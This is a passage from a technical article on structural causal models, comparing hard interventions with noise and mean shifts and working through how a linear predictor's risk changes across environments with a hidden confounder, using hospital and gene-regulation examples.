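# Noise interventions and hard interventions in structural causal models, and how a predictor transfers between environments

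## Structural causal models, environments and prediction risk

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable in a system, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a random noise term. Statisticians use these models to describe how data change between settings, such as hospitals, laboratories or years, and to work out whether a prediction rule from one setting will hold in the next. The change may alter the noise that feeds into a variable and leave every causal link in place, or it may set the variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer act on it. How much of the old prediction rule remains useful depends on which of these happened.

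Hospitals are a common example of environments that a predictor has to transfer between. Hundreds of US hospitals have run the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in four health systems. For the original version, the chance that a patient with sepsis scored higher than a patient without it ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites. They suggest that the model's results may have been weak partly because it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so this input partly reflects local habits. The spread in accuracy does not by itself show what differed between the sites, since the share of patients with sepsis also ranged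 from 2.2% to 7.1%.

Suppose a new hospital adopts a model that predicts organ failure partly from blood pressure. The hospital's monitors might read 5 mmHg too high. Sicker patients would still show lower readings than healthier ones, and subtracting 5 would correct the model's input. Alternatively, the hospital's protocol might require staff to use drugs to hold every patient at the same target pressure. The reading would then carry almost no information about how ill the patient is, and subtracting a constant would not restore it.

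Something like the monitor problem occurs in practice. In *Superior precision of clinical predictions after CD3-relativisation to align flow cytometry data*, models trained on one flow cytometer (a laser instrument that counts types of cell) and applied to others still separated people with antibodies to a common virus from people without them, but the predictions were systematically biased.

A faulty monitor changes only the recorded pressure. If the new hospital instead gave every patient extra fluid, the pressure itself might rise by a similar amount, which would also change whatever the pressure affects. We need the equations to distinguish such cases.

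### The equations and their graph

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the usual definition. With ε for the noise, it is a list of assignments

X_i := f_i(pa_i, ε_i), for i = 1, …, d,

where pa_i stands for the parents of X_i, meaning its direct causes among the other variables, f_i is a function and ε_i is the noise term, the part of X_i that the listed causes do not determine. The sign := marks a direction. If Y := 2X, then doubling X by hand doubles Y, but forcing Y to a new value does nothing to X, even though the algebra allows X = Y/2.

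The graph of the model has one node per variable and an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects. A variable's descendants are the variables one can reach by following arrows forward, and its ancestors are those one can reach by following them backward. If the graph has no cycles, one can generate data by drawing the noise terms and then computing each variable after its parents. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the model supplies both a joint distribution and a procedure for producing it. The joint distribution alone does not determine what happens when somebody changes one step of the procedure.

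The standard definition requires the noise terms to be independent of one another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) explains that if two noise terms were dependent, some further variable missing from the model should be causing the dependence. If that variable is unobserved and influences both a covariate (an input to the predictor) and the outcome, it is a hidden confounder. *Causal discovery in heavy-tailed models* (2019) also requires the confounder to reach each of the two variables by a path of arrows that does not run through the other. A variable that affects the outcome only through the covariate is therefore an ancestor of both but does not confound them.

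A small example with one hidden confounder H, one covariate X and one outcome Y is enough for most of what follows:

X = H + εX
Y = X + 2H + εY

H, εX and εY are independent standard normal variables. The analyst observes X and Y but not H. The equations come from *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019), but omit an observed variable that shifts X in the paper's version. *Anchor regression* also suggests an example of such a system, in which X and Y are the activities of two genes and H is the activity of a third, unmeasured gene that regulates both. Intervening to raise X by one unit raises Y by one unit. In undisturbed data, however, high X tends to occur with high H, which also raises Y directly.

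### How noise spreads through a linear model

When every equation is linear, one line holds the whole model:

Z = BZ + ε.

Z is the column of all variables and ε the column of their noise terms. The entry of the matrix B in row i and column j is the coefficient with which variable j enters the equation for variable i, and it is zero where the graph has no arrow. Since Z stands on both sides, one moves BZ to the left and inverts:

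Z = (I − B)^(-1) ε,

with I the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when the graph has no loops. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow loops as well, provided that I − B is still invertible.

For a graph without loops the inverse equals I + B + B² + …, a sum that stops after finitely many terms. The term I delivers each noise term to its own variable, B passes it along one arrow, B² along two arrows, and so on. An entry of the inverse is therefore a sum over all routes from one variable to another, where each route contributes the product of the coefficients along it. In the example, with H's own noise written εH (so that H = εH), the entries are these:

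| Variable | Weight of εH | Weight of εX | Weight of εY |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The 3 in the last row is the sum of 2 from the direct arrow from H to Y and 1 from the path through X. The zeros appear because noise travels only downstream, so a disturbance that enters at X affects Y but not H.

Another convention, used by Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) in *Causality-oriented robustness*, includes only the observed variables in Z and allows their noise terms to be correlated. In the example, the noise of X is then H + εX and the noise of Y is 2H + εY, with covariance 2. The two conventions describe the same data on X and Y. *Unsupervised domain adaptation under hidden confounding* (2024) also notes that dependent noise in the covariate and the outcome is equivalent to a hidden confounder. When H is left out of Z, a change in H appears as a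 simultaneous change in several noise terms.

### Environments, least squares and the worst case

An environment is a setting in which the data follow one fixed distribution. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, separates the environments that supplied data from a much larger collection in which the predictor may have to work. If the data come from ten countries, for instance, the larger collection might be every country in the world. For a linear predictor with coefficients b, the squared-error risk in environment e is

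R_e(b) = E[(Y^e − bᵀX^e)²],

the average squared gap between the outcome and the prediction. Ordinary least squares chooses the b with the smallest risk on the training distribution. (All variables here have mean zero in training, so the predictor needs no constant term.)

To see what least squares picks up, write the outcome as Y = βᵀX + η. The vector β holds the coefficients that the covariates have in Y's own equation, with zeros for covariates that are not direct causes, and η collects everything else that enters Y, hidden confounders included. The least-squares coefficients are then

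b_OLS = β + E[XXᵀ]^(-1) E[Xη].

If the covariates X are uncorrelated with η, the second term is zero and least squares returns the causal coefficients β. A hidden confounder generally makes X and η correlated, and least squares then returns β plus the nonzero second term.

This is no mistake as long as nothing changes. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, mention vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians give them to severely ill patients, so their use goes together with higher mortality. Somebody who wants to predict deaths on the same ward, under the same doctors, should use that association, because a prescription is evidence of severe illness that may appear nowhere else in the record. The same algebra gives the size of the benefit. The coefficients β have a training risk that exceeds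 the least-squares risk by

E[Xη]ᵀ E[XXᵀ]^(-1) E[Xη],

which is never negative and is zero only when X and η are uncorrelated. Nor does the point depend on linearity. Among all functions of X, the conditional mean of Y given X has the smallest squared-error risk, and the conditional mean draws on every association between them, causal or not.

The causal predictor uses b = β and incurs this loss. It uses only the outcome's direct causes, with the coefficients from the outcome's equation. Finding β from data is a separate problem, and often a difficult one because the data don't include the hidden part of η.

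Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the environments the predictor will face. One way to compare predictors across environments is by their worst-case risk, the largest value of R_e(b) over a stated set of environments. Suppose one predictor has risks of 1, 1 and 6 in three hospitals, and another has a risk of 3 in each. The first is better on average and in two of the three hospitals, but its worst-case risk is 6, compared with 3 for the second. A cautious buyer who does not know which hospital comes next might well choose the second.

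The predictor that minimises the worst-case risk depends heavily on the stated set. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that if the set contains only the training distribution, minimising the worst-case risk is least squares, whereas if it contains every intervention on the covariates, however strong, the minimiser is the causal predictor. Most realistic sets lie somewhere between. Protecting against changes that never occur reduces a predictor's accuracy under ordinary conditions.

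### Changes in the covariates and changes in the outcome given the covariates

Machine-learning researchers usually classify changes of environment by which distribution changes. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and applied to an older population. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, perhaps because a new treatment protocol changes the outcomes of patients with the same features. A covariate shift is usually the milder problem because the relation between inputs and outcome still holds, but a straight line fitted to a curved relation can still predict badly where the training data were sparse.

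Deciding which of these has occurred is harder than defining them. In a fictional case from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and investigators find that the inputs are distributed differently there. They reweight the data, a standard remedy for covariate shift, but this helps little because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which has also changed the relation between the recorded vital signs and sepsis. The equipment needs calibration.

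A single intervention on a covariate can change both distributions. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give more often to severe cases, where severity is unobserved and also lowers the chance of recovery. In an invented example, half of all patients are severe cases, and treatment raises the chance of recovery from 60% to 70% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Doctors in the old hospital treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The new hospital treats a randomly chosen 90% of all patients.

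| | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive the treatment | 50% | 90% |
| Severe cases among the treated | 80% | 50% |
| Recovery among the treated | 74% | 80% |
| Recovery among the untreated | 76% | 70% |

The protocol intervenes only on the treatment, so the patients, their severity and the effect of the drug stay the same. But it changes both the share of treated patients, P(X), and the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, P(Y | X). A predictor trained at the old hospital would predict a slightly lower recovery rate for treated patients than for untreated ones, but at the new hospital their rate is ten percentage points higher.

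A change in the hidden confounder can have the same double effect without any intervention on the treatment. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a hidden variable causes both covariates and outcome, a change in its distribution can alter P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) together. The distribution of covariates and outcome given the hidden variable stays the same, but this is little help to an analyst who cannot observe that variable. Barboza and colleagues add that even the average outcome under an intervention may change. With the numbers above, treating everybody would give 80% recovery when half the patients are severe cases, but 74% when four in five are.

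Barboza and colleagues also associate covariate shift with interventions upstream of the outcome that leave P(Y | X) unchanged. Upstream interventions leave it unchanged when no hidden confounder links the covariates to the outcome, but in the running example H links them. If a new environment adds a positive constant to εX, a given value of X goes with a lower H than in training, so the expected outcome at that value falls, even though H still affects X as before. If the new environment replaces X with an independent random draw, X carries no information about H.

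## What hard and noise interventions change in the model

Adding a constant to εX and replacing X with an independent random draw both change the equation for X in the running example and leave the equations for H and Y as they were. This relies on the assumption, which Tian and Pearl (2001) call modularity in *Causal Discovery from Changes*, that each variable's equation describes a separate mechanism that can change without influencing the others. Under this assumption, a change at one variable may alter the distribution of that variable and of its descendants, but of no other variable.

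For variable number j, the linear model has the equation

Z_j = B_j Z + ε_j,

where B_j is row j of B and holds the coefficients of the variable's parents. An intervention can change the row, the noise term or both.

### Six changes to one equation

| Operation | Row j of B | Noise term | (I − B)^(-1) | Dependence on parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hard intervention | all zeros | a constant x | changes | none |
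| Randomised hard intervention | all zeros | an independent draw W | changes | none |
| Mean shift | same | ε_j + c | same | same coefficients, new level |
| Variance shift | same | new spread | same | same coefficients, more or less scatter |
| New noise distribution | same | any new distribution | same | same coefficients, scatter of a new shape |
| Mechanism change | new coefficients | usually the same | changes | continues with new strength |

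A constant hard intervention replaces the whole right-hand side of the equation for Z_j with a number, Z_j := x. For example, a protocol that gives every patient 10 mg of a drug fixes the dose, which previously depended on how ill the patient looked to the doctor. Geneticists do much the same when they knock out a gene, so that the cell makes none of its product however strongly other genes activate it. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives perfect knock-outs as a real example of hard interventions. An imperfect knock-out may leave the gene working in some cells, where the old equation still holds.

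In a randomised hard intervention the value comes from a random draw W that is independent of everything upstream, so Z_j := W. The standard example is a drug trial in which a coin toss decides who receives the drug. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) defines the operation through the joint density. Without an intervention, the density of all the variables is a product with one factor p(x_i | pa_i) for each variable. Afterwards it is

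p̃(x_j) · ∏_{i≠j} p(x_i | pa_i),

where p̃ is the density of the random draw. Only the factor for the target has changed, and the new factor does not mention the target's parents. Experiments on genes may fit this version better than the constant one. Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, recover causal graphs from large genetic screens, and they assume interventions that replace the distribution of the target gene without necessarily fixing it at one value.

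A mean shift adds a constant to the noise term and leaves the rest of the equation unchanged: Z_j := B_j Z + ε_j + c. It can describe a faulty or recalibrated sensor if the recorded value has its own variable, with the true value as its parent. For the monitor that reads 5 mmHg too high, c is 5.

A variance shift changes the spread of the noise but not its mean, as when a laboratory switches to an instrument that is right on average but less precise. We can write the shift as ε_j + W, which adds an independent draw W to the noise, or as s·ε_j, which scales the noise by s and its variance by s². Only multiplication can describe a switch to a more precise instrument, because adding an independent draw never reduces the variance.

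Mean shifts and variance shifts are special cases of replacing the noise distribution. If an analyser starts to return occasional extreme values, perhaps because samples clot, the noise gains a heavy tail. When these values are rare and occur in both directions, the mean may hardly move, and a check of average readings would miss the problem. Shen and colleagues allow for all of these changes at once by giving each environment e its own noise distribution ε^e and keeping B the same everywhere.

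A mechanism change alters the coefficients. Suppose X in the running example is the dose of a drug and H is the severity of the illness. If a new guideline led doctors to respond half as strongly to severity, X = H + εX would become X = 0.5H + εX. The arrow from H to X would remain, but its coefficient would be halved.

A gene knock-down may be a mechanism change or a mean shift, depending on the scale on which the model is linear. It reduces a gene's output without switching it off, so the gene's regulators still act on it and the intervention is soft. Suppose the output falls to 30% of its usual level. If the model is linear in the concentrations, the new equation is X := 0.3(H + εX). The coefficient and the noise both shrink, so the knock-down is a mechanism change. If the model is linear in the logarithms of the concentrations, the knock-down adds log 0.3, about −1.2, to the log concentration,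 which is a mean shift. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) makes the same point about substances that amplify messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, by a fixed factor. An analyst who can choose the scale therefore has some choice over which kind of change to deal with.

Real protocols can also cut some arrows and keep others. For example, a hospital might set each dose by a formula based on body weight. The dose then depends on weight but not on the doctor's impression of severity, so only some entries in the new row of B are zero. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) lists rules that set a variable to a function of other variables as conditional interventions. Whether one behaves more like a hard or a soft intervention depends largely on what happens to the hidden confounder. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) therefore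 has a separate category, confounding-removing interventions, for those that break the dependence between the covariates and the hidden confounder. The weight-based formula belongs in this category if severity and weight are unrelated, but if heavier patients tend to be more severely ill, the dose still carries some information about severity.

### How shifts spread, and how a cut changes the routes

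A noise intervention changes ε to ε + v, where v has one entry per variable and is zero wherever nothing happens. Since B is the same as before, the new values are

Z^v = (I − B)^(-1) (ε + v) = Z + (I − B)^(-1) v.

The shift follows the same paths as the noise, with the same weights. In the running example, a shift of 1 at H raises X by 1 and Y by 3. The effects of several shifts add up.

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, use this to calculate how much a rejected loan applicant would have to change to be approved. They account for knock-on effects, since a higher income, for example, may also alter the applicant's debt ratio. The matrix (I − B)^(-1), which they call the propagation matrix, converts the applicant's direct changes into the total change in all the features. They can compute it once and use it for every applicant, whichever features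 that applicant acts on. They caution that this would not work for hard interventions, whose propagation matrix generally depends on which variables the intervention sets.

In a graph without loops, there is a short formula for the new matrix. Write P for (I − B)^(-1), so that P_ik is the weight with which the noise of variable k reaches variable i. After a hard intervention on variable j, the weight for any k other than j becomes

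P_ik − P_ij P_jk.

The subtracted product adds up all the routes from k to i that pass through j, and the hard intervention has blocked exactly these. For a hard intervention on X in the running example, the new weights are:

| Variable | Weight of εH | Weight of the value set at X | Weight of εY |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The weight of εH on Y falls from 3 to 2 because the path through X is gone and only the direct arrow from H remains. If H now increased by 1, Y would rise by 2 and X would not change.

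The middle column is the same as before the intervention. The value set at X still affects Y through the arrow from X to Y, so raising that value by 1 raises Y by 1, just as a mean shift of 1 does. The two kinds of intervention work the same way downstream of the target and differ only in whether upstream influences still reach it. This difference disappears when the target has no parents. For example, the row for H is already zero, so a hard intervention on H only gives it a new noise distribution.

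A variable's distribution may change even when its equation has not, because changes in its ancestors affect it. Shen and colleagues point out that if a variable's noise has the same distribution in every environment, no intervention has acted on the variable directly or through a hidden variable that affects it, even if the variable's own distribution varies. Comparing histograms variable by variable is therefore a poor way to find where an intervention took place.

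### A hard intervention written as a shift

One can also describe a hard intervention without touching B. Setting Z_j to x has the same result as keeping the old equation and adding the shift

v_j = x − B_j Z − ε_j.

The shift cancels what the parents and the noise contribute and puts x in their place. In the running example it is v_X = x − H − εX. Passing it through the old propagation matrix gives

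Y = 3εH + (εX + v_X) + εY = x + 2εH + εY,

which agrees with the new matrix. For a randomised hard intervention, W takes the place of x.

So a hard intervention is formally a shift, but a peculiar one, since it has to be different for every patient. Staff who hold everyone's blood pressure at 90 mmHg must raise it by 20 in a patient who would otherwise be at 70, and by 5 in one who would be at 85. The shift is thus strongly related to the variables that it cancels. In the running example its covariance with H is −1, and so is its covariance with εX. (If the hospital records how much of the drug each patient needed, that record may contain much of the information about severity that the pressure reading has lost.)

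Results about shift interventions usually exclude this case. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow v to be random and to act on X, Y and H, but they require it to be independent of ε. Without independence, the algebra still gives the right values of Z, but a guarantee whose proof relies on independence no longer applies. A method with such a guarantee for shifts may therefore fail to handle hard interventions, even though every hard intervention is a shift.

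An ordinary constant shift can copy a hard intervention in one respect. *Matching a Desired Causal State via Shift Interventions* (2021) proves that for any causal model and any desired set of means there is exactly one constant shift that produces those means. In a linear model one finds it by multiplying the desired change in the means by I − B. To copy the means that result from X := 2, one adds 2 to εX. The means then agree, but the spread and the dependence do not:

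| | Undisturbed | εX raised by 2 | X := 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of X | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean of Y | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of X | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Variance of Y | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Covariance of X and H | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last three rows matter a great deal for prediction, because a predictor that uses X relies partly on the covariance between X and H. They may not matter to a biologist who wants to move the average activity of some genes to a target.

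### Large shifts and cut arrows

A very large random shift can look almost like a cut. Suppose a new environment adds an independent normal draw V with variance τ² to the noise of X, so that X = H + εX + V. The coefficient of H is still 1, and so is the covariance of X and H. But the correlation between them is

1 / √(2 + τ²),

which is 0.71 without V, 0.10 when τ² is 98 and 0.01 when τ² is 9,998. The influence of H is still there in full, but the variation in V drowns it. A hard intervention brings the correlation to exactly zero.

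The two cases also differ when the analyst knows the values of V or W. After a noise intervention, subtracting V from X recovers the old X, with all its information about H. After a randomised hard intervention, subtracting W from X leaves zero for everyone.

Adding a large constant, such as 1,000, to every patient's X moves the whole distribution but leaves the correlation with H at 0.71. The correlation changes according to how much the shift varies among the observations analysed together. If an analyst pools data from many hospitals, each with its own large constant shift, most of the variation in X comes from differences between hospitals, and the pooled data resemble the case with V. Within each hospital, the correlation is unchanged.

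Whether an intervention is hard also doesn't depend on its size. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) uses "hard" for interventions that sever a variable from its parents, and "strong" for hard interventions whose effect is large enough, relative to the noise, for a statistical test to detect. For example, a protocol that sets every dose to the old average dose is a hard intervention, even though it leaves the average unchanged.

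### When the model leaves out the hidden confounder

The classification so far assumes that H is one of the variables in Z. In the smaller model of Shen and colleagues, H is instead part of the noise of X and Y. X then has no parents, so its row of B is already zero. A hard intervention on X therefore changes only the noise, not B or the propagation matrix. The noise of X becomes W, and its covariance with the noise of Y drops from 2 to 0.

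On paper, then, the hard intervention has become a noise intervention. This does not bring it within reach of every result about noise interventions. The basic assumption of Shen and colleagues is that one reference environment has the smallest noise. More exactly, if one subtracts its matrix of noise second moments (the average squares and products of the noise terms) from that of any other environment, the result must have no negative eigenvalues. With w for the average of W², subtracting the undisturbed matrix from the matrix after the hard intervention gives

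| | Noise of X | Noise of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of X | w − 2 | −2 |
| Noise of Y | −2 | 0 |

The determinant is −4 for every w, so one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. Neither environment can therefore serve as the reference for the other. Shen and colleagues also prove their results under weaker conditions, but cutting an arrow from a hidden confounder cannot safely be treated as a special case of added noise.

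Leaving out H can also make a mechanism change look like a variance shift. In the smaller model, the noise of X is H + εX. If an environment doubles this noise, it becomes 2H + 2εX, which doubles the coefficient of H in the full model. An analyst who sees only X and Y cannot always tell whether a hidden variable has become more variable or its effect has become stronger. From here on, "noise intervention" and "hard intervention" therefore refer to the model that includes H, unless the text mentions the smaller one.

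### Where the terms come from

Statisticians began with hard interventions. In the 1930s Ronald Fisher built his theory of experiments on random assignment, which makes a treatment independent of its usual causes. Economists can seldom assign anything at random, and Tian and Pearl trace the idea of learning from milder changes to the economist Kevin Hoover. In 1990 Hoover tried to infer the direction of causation between variables such as employment and the money supply from how the statistics changed after sudden events, like a tax reform or a labour dispute. He assumed that disturbing the mechanism behind a cause changes the probability of the cause given the effect, but not the probability of the effect given the cause.

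Tian and Pearl generalized this for discrete variables by defining a mechanism change at a variable as one that replaces its table of probabilities given its parents and leaves the tables of all other variables unchanged. Fixing the variable at one value is a special case. They assume that the set of parents stays the same, so the diagram still shows the arrows into a fixed variable, even though its parents no longer affect it.

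Korb, Hope and colleagues (2004), in *Varieties of causal intervention*, introduced a distinction between independent and dependent interventions. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, made a similar distinction between structural and parametric interventions, informally called "hard" and "soft". They add a switch to the graph, a variable with no causes of its own and a single arrow into the target X. While the switch is off, the system behaves as usual. Turning on the switch for a structural intervention replaces P(X | parents) with P(X | switch on) and removes the arrows from the parents. For a parametric intervention, the replacement is P(X | parents, switch on), and the arrows remain. Eberhardt and Scheines regard the two as opposite ends of a continuum.

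Their main example of a parametric intervention is income. A researcher could in principle assign incomes at random, but this would be enormously expensive, and it would be wrong to leave some people with too little to live on. Adding $10,000 a year to each person's existing income avoids this problem, and income still depends on education, parents' income and social position. Sometimes a structural intervention may not be possible. They cite the philosopher John Campbell, who argued that one cannot make a belief independent of a person's earlier beliefs and experiences, or that if one could, it would be doubtful that this was still the same person. Kocaoglu, Jaber and colleagues (2019) give a more practical reason in *Reverse-engineering causal graphs with soft interventions*. In biology and medicine, it is hard to cut off the influence of a variable's causes but often easier to perturb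 the variable.

Eberhardt and Scheines also compared how many experiments it takes to discover an unknown causal graph with each kind of intervention. With N variables and one intervention per experiment, researchers need N − 1 experiments in the worst case, whichever kind they use. If they can intervene on many variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough with structural interventions, and one is enough with parametric interventions. For 16 variables, that is five experiments versus one. Structural interventions need more experiments because randomising two variables together erases any arrow between them, whereas two shifts do not interfere with each other.

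These counts assume no hidden confounders, no loops in the graph, and a sample large enough to reveal every independence without error. The single parametric experiment also requires more statistical tests, and more data for each. With hidden confounders, parametric interventions cannot distinguish some graphs. Eberhardt and Scheines conclude that neither kind of intervention is stronger than the other in general. This seems right, and it means that "soft" interventions are not necessarily less informative.

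However, their division is too coarse to show what a predictor can carry over from one environment to another. It groups mean shifts, variance shifts and changed coefficients together as parametric, because each gives X a new distribution given its parents and keeps the arrows in the graph. Of the three, only changed coefficients alter the propagation matrix.

### Competing uses of "soft" and "shift"

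Later authors use various names for both kinds of intervention. Hard interventions are also called "surgical", "perfect", "ideal", "atomic", "structural" or "independent" interventions, or "do-interventions". Soft interventions are also called "imperfect", "parametric", "dependent" or "conditional", and Eberhardt's *Weak Interventions and Instrumental Variables* adds "weak". Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe their shift interventions as a special case of a parametric, imperfect or dependent intervention, or of a mechanism change.

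The term "soft intervention" has several meanings. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022) defines a soft intervention as one that changes the coefficients and keeps the noise the same, and a hard intervention as one that sets the coefficients to zero and the noise to a constant. A recalibrated sensor fits neither definition, because its coefficients stay the same and its noise gains a constant. *SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) uses "soft" more broadly, to include shifted noise, rescaled noise and changed functions. A theorem about soft interventions in the first sense need not hold for those in the second, so one has to check which definition a theorem uses before applying it.

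Papers similarly disagree over whether a hard intervention is a kind of soft one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats soft interventions as more general because it lets them replace a variable's equation with any function of the other variables, including a constant. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) says that neither notion is more general. It defines a soft intervention as one that adds a new direct cause to a variable and keeps the old ones, which rules out setting the variable to a constant. The two papers disagree only about whether "soft" should imply that the old causes still act, not about how any particular intervention behaves.

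The meaning of "shift" also varies. *Causal Structure Learning* and Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow the added quantity to be random, and *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) describes a shift intervention as changing both the mean and the variance. An independent random shift usually widens the spread of the noise, and it also changes the noise's mean if the shift's own mean is not zero.

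From here on, "soft" covers every change that leaves a variable's causes acting on it, so no intervention is both hard and soft. A noise intervention is a soft intervention that changes only the distribution of the noise, and a "mechanism change" is a soft intervention that alters the equation itself. Tian and Pearl use "mechanism change" more broadly. A "mean shift" adds a constant to the noise within each environment. A shift that varies at random within an environment counts as a variance shift, combined with a mean shift if its average is not zero.

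## One predictor under a shifted covariate and under a cut arrow

In the running example, X = H + εX and Y = X + 2H + εY, with independent standard normal noise. A linear predictor multiplies X by a single number b to predict Y, so we can compute its risk exactly both after a shift in X and after a hard intervention on X. The best value of b differs between the two cases.

### A shift in X

Suppose a new environment adds t to X, so that X = t + H + εX. The equation for Y stays the same, and the prediction error is

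Y − bX = (1 − b)X + 2H + εY = (1 − b)(t + εX) + (3 − b)H + εY.

The noise terms are independent and have mean zero, so when one squares this and takes the average, all the cross products vanish. The risk is

(1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1,

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best coefficient,

b = 1 + 2/(t² + 2).

The formulas depend on t only through t². They also hold when the shift is random and independent of the noise, with t² replaced by the shift's second moment.

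The best b is also a weighted average of 1 and 3. A one-unit change in X comes with a one-unit change in Y if it is due to εX or the shift, and with a three-unit change if it is due to H. In undisturbed data, εX and H contribute equally to the variance of X, so the best b is 2. A shift adds variation in X that is not due to H, which moves the best b towards the causal value of 1.

Training data may already contain shifts. In Rothenhäusler and colleagues' version of the example, a coin toss A adds either 1 or −1 to X, as if the data came from two experimental batches. The second moment of this shift is 1, so least squares on the pooled data gives b = 5/3. On new data with t = 1.8, they compare this coefficient with the causal coefficient 1 and the coefficient 2 obtained by removing the batch differences. The formula gives a best b of 1.38 with a risk of 4.24, and every coefficient between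 about 1.10 and 1.67 has a lower risk than all three.

### A cut arrow

Now suppose the new environment sets X to an independent draw W with second moment s². The error is (1 − b)W + 2H + εY, and the risk is

(1 − b)² s² + 5.

The best b is 1 for every s above 0. If s is 0, X is always zero and b makes no difference. The 5 is the variance of 2H + εY, and no predictor based on X can reduce it, because X is now independent of H.

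The table compares a shift of 1.8 with a hard intervention that sets X to 1.8 for everyone, so t² = s² = 3.24. It splits each risk into the square of the average error and the variance of the error. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) splits the risk in any environment the same way.

| Coefficient | Squared average error, both cases | Error variance after the shift | Risk after the shift | Error variance after the hard intervention | Risk after the hard intervention |
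|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 (best with no shift) | 3.24 | 3 | 6.24 | 5 | 8.24 |
| b = 5/3 (least squares on the pooled training data) | 1.44 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5 | 6.44 |
| b = 1 (causal) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average error is the same in both cases, so they differ only in the variance of the error. After the shift, patients with a high H still tend to have a high X. A coefficient above 1 gives them a higher prediction, which is right because H also raises Y directly. After the hard intervention, X is the same for everyone, so the variance is 5 whatever the coefficient.

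X has a second moment of 5.24 after the shift but only 3.24 after the hard intervention. Matching them makes the contrast stronger. With s² = 5.24, the hard-intervention risks of the first two coefficients rise to 10.24 and 7.33.

Writing the risk in another way covers both cases with one formula:

5 − 4(b − 1)E[XH] + (b − 1)² E[X²].

The last term is the error added by departing from the causal coefficient, and it grows with the size of X. The middle term is the reduction in error from using the information X carries about H. A shift of any size t leaves E[XH] at 1, but a hard intervention sets it to 0, which removes the reduction but not the added error. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* uses the same kind of split for predictors of any shape.

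The distribution of X therefore does not show which predictor to use. Suppose a hospital replaces each patient's X with a random draw from X's original distribution, normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The distribution of X stays the same, but the risk of b = 2 rises from 3 to 7, while the risk of the causal predictor stays at 5. An analyst who thought it equally likely that the hospital had done this or had changed nothing would do best with b = 1.5, which has an expected risk of 4.5.

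### Where the causal predictor overtakes

After a shift, a coefficient b above 1 predicts better than the causal coefficient when (b − 1)E[X²] < 4. Since E[X²] is t² + 2, the coefficient 5/3 predicts better when |t| is below 2, and the coefficient 2 does when |t| is below √2, about 1.41. After a hard intervention with s above 0, neither predicts better than the causal coefficient.

The best coefficient for a given size of shift satisfies (b − 1)E[X²] = 2, which is half the limit. A predictor that is best for one size of shift therefore beats the causal predictor until E[X²] reaches twice its value at that shift.

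| Shift for which b is best | b | Beats the causal predictor while |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 2 | \|t\| < 1.41 |
| t² = 1 | 1.67 | \|t\| < 2 |
| t² = 5 | 1.29 | \|t\| < 3.46 |

The same rule applies to other linear models with one covariate, provided the shift enters only at the covariate. Shen and colleagues give an example where the causal coefficient is 2, X has variance 1, and the covariance between X and Y − 2X is 0.5. Least squares on undisturbed data gives a coefficient of 2.5, which should predict better than the causal coefficient until the second moment of the shift reaches 1. Their plot of the errors shows the same general pattern. The causal predictor's error is constant, but the predictor does worse for small and moderate shifts.

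The rule leaves a fair amount of room for underestimating the shifts, but a predictor can lose far more against the causal predictor than it can gain. The lowest possible risk at a shift of t is 5 − 4/(t² + 2), so the largest possible gain over the causal predictor is 2 when t is 0, 0.76 when t is 1.8 and 0.04 when t is 10. The possible loss has no limit. At t = 10, the coefficient 5/3 has a risk of about 48 and the coefficient 2 has a risk of 103, compared with 5 for the causal predictor. If a new environment could plausibly bring a shift of that size, the causal predictor seems the safer choice, and using it sacrifices little accuracy.

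It insures only against changes in X, however. If the new environment adds t to H instead, the risk is

(3 − b)²(t² + 1) + (1 − b)² + 1.

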